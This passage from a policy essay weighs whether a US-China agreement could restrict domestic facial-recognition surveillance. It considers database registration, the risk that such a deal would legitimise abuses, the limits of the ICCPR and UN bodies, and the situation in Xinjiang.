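Beijing could probably sign something like the European text without changing much. It already describes its campaign in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and Chinese judges answer to the Party, so they would not be the independent check the Europeans intended. The United States would have trouble with the same text because most American police work for states and cities, which would resist a rule Washington had negotiated with China. Lawyers would also dispute whether a ban on scanning crowds covered an immigration officer who points a phone at one person in the street.

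Registration of large face databases would be easier to agree on than a ban. Each government could publish the number of its databases and the purposes their operators declare, which would expose few secrets. Outsiders could compare the Chinese figures with police tenders. But neither state could make the other correct a false figure, and even accurate figures would add little to either state's security.

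### Would a bargain legitimise surveillance?

Human-rights advocates could also object that an agreement forbidding some kinds of domestic surveillance may appear to approve the rest. If Washington signed a rule with a counter-terrorism exception, China could answer criticism of its Xinjiang police by saying that the United States had accepted the exception. American officials could make the same argument in US courts or Congress. Either government might also say less about the other's abuses to preserve the agreement. The people under surveillance would have no part in the negotiations.

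One reply is that domestic limits belong in rights law and the courts. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. A state owes that duty to individuals, so it remains bound when a rival breaks the rule. Under an arms-control agreement, each side can usually stop complying if the other cheats, but people in Chicago should not lose protection from the FBI because the police in Urumqi broke an agreement.

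The Covenant is weaker in practice. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people cannot sue in American courts on the basis of its rights articles alone. It also maintains that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory, so on that view Article 17 does not protect the NSA's targets in China. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant disagrees. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, so it has only a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong, as it did under British rule, and the committee reviews the territory's record.

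Other UN bodies have not done much better. In August 2022 the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report.

Human-rights law currently offers people in Xinjiang very little protection, and a bilateral deal probably couldn't offer more, because the United States would have no good way to check compliance and would lose little if China cheated. American residents can already challenge surveillance in court and lobby Congress, and a deal with Beijing might complicate both. The two governments would do better to leave domestic policing out of a security agreement and to state in the text that nothing in it authorises surveillance that human-rights law forbids. China might refuse that sentence, or sign it and say that its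 own laws already comply.
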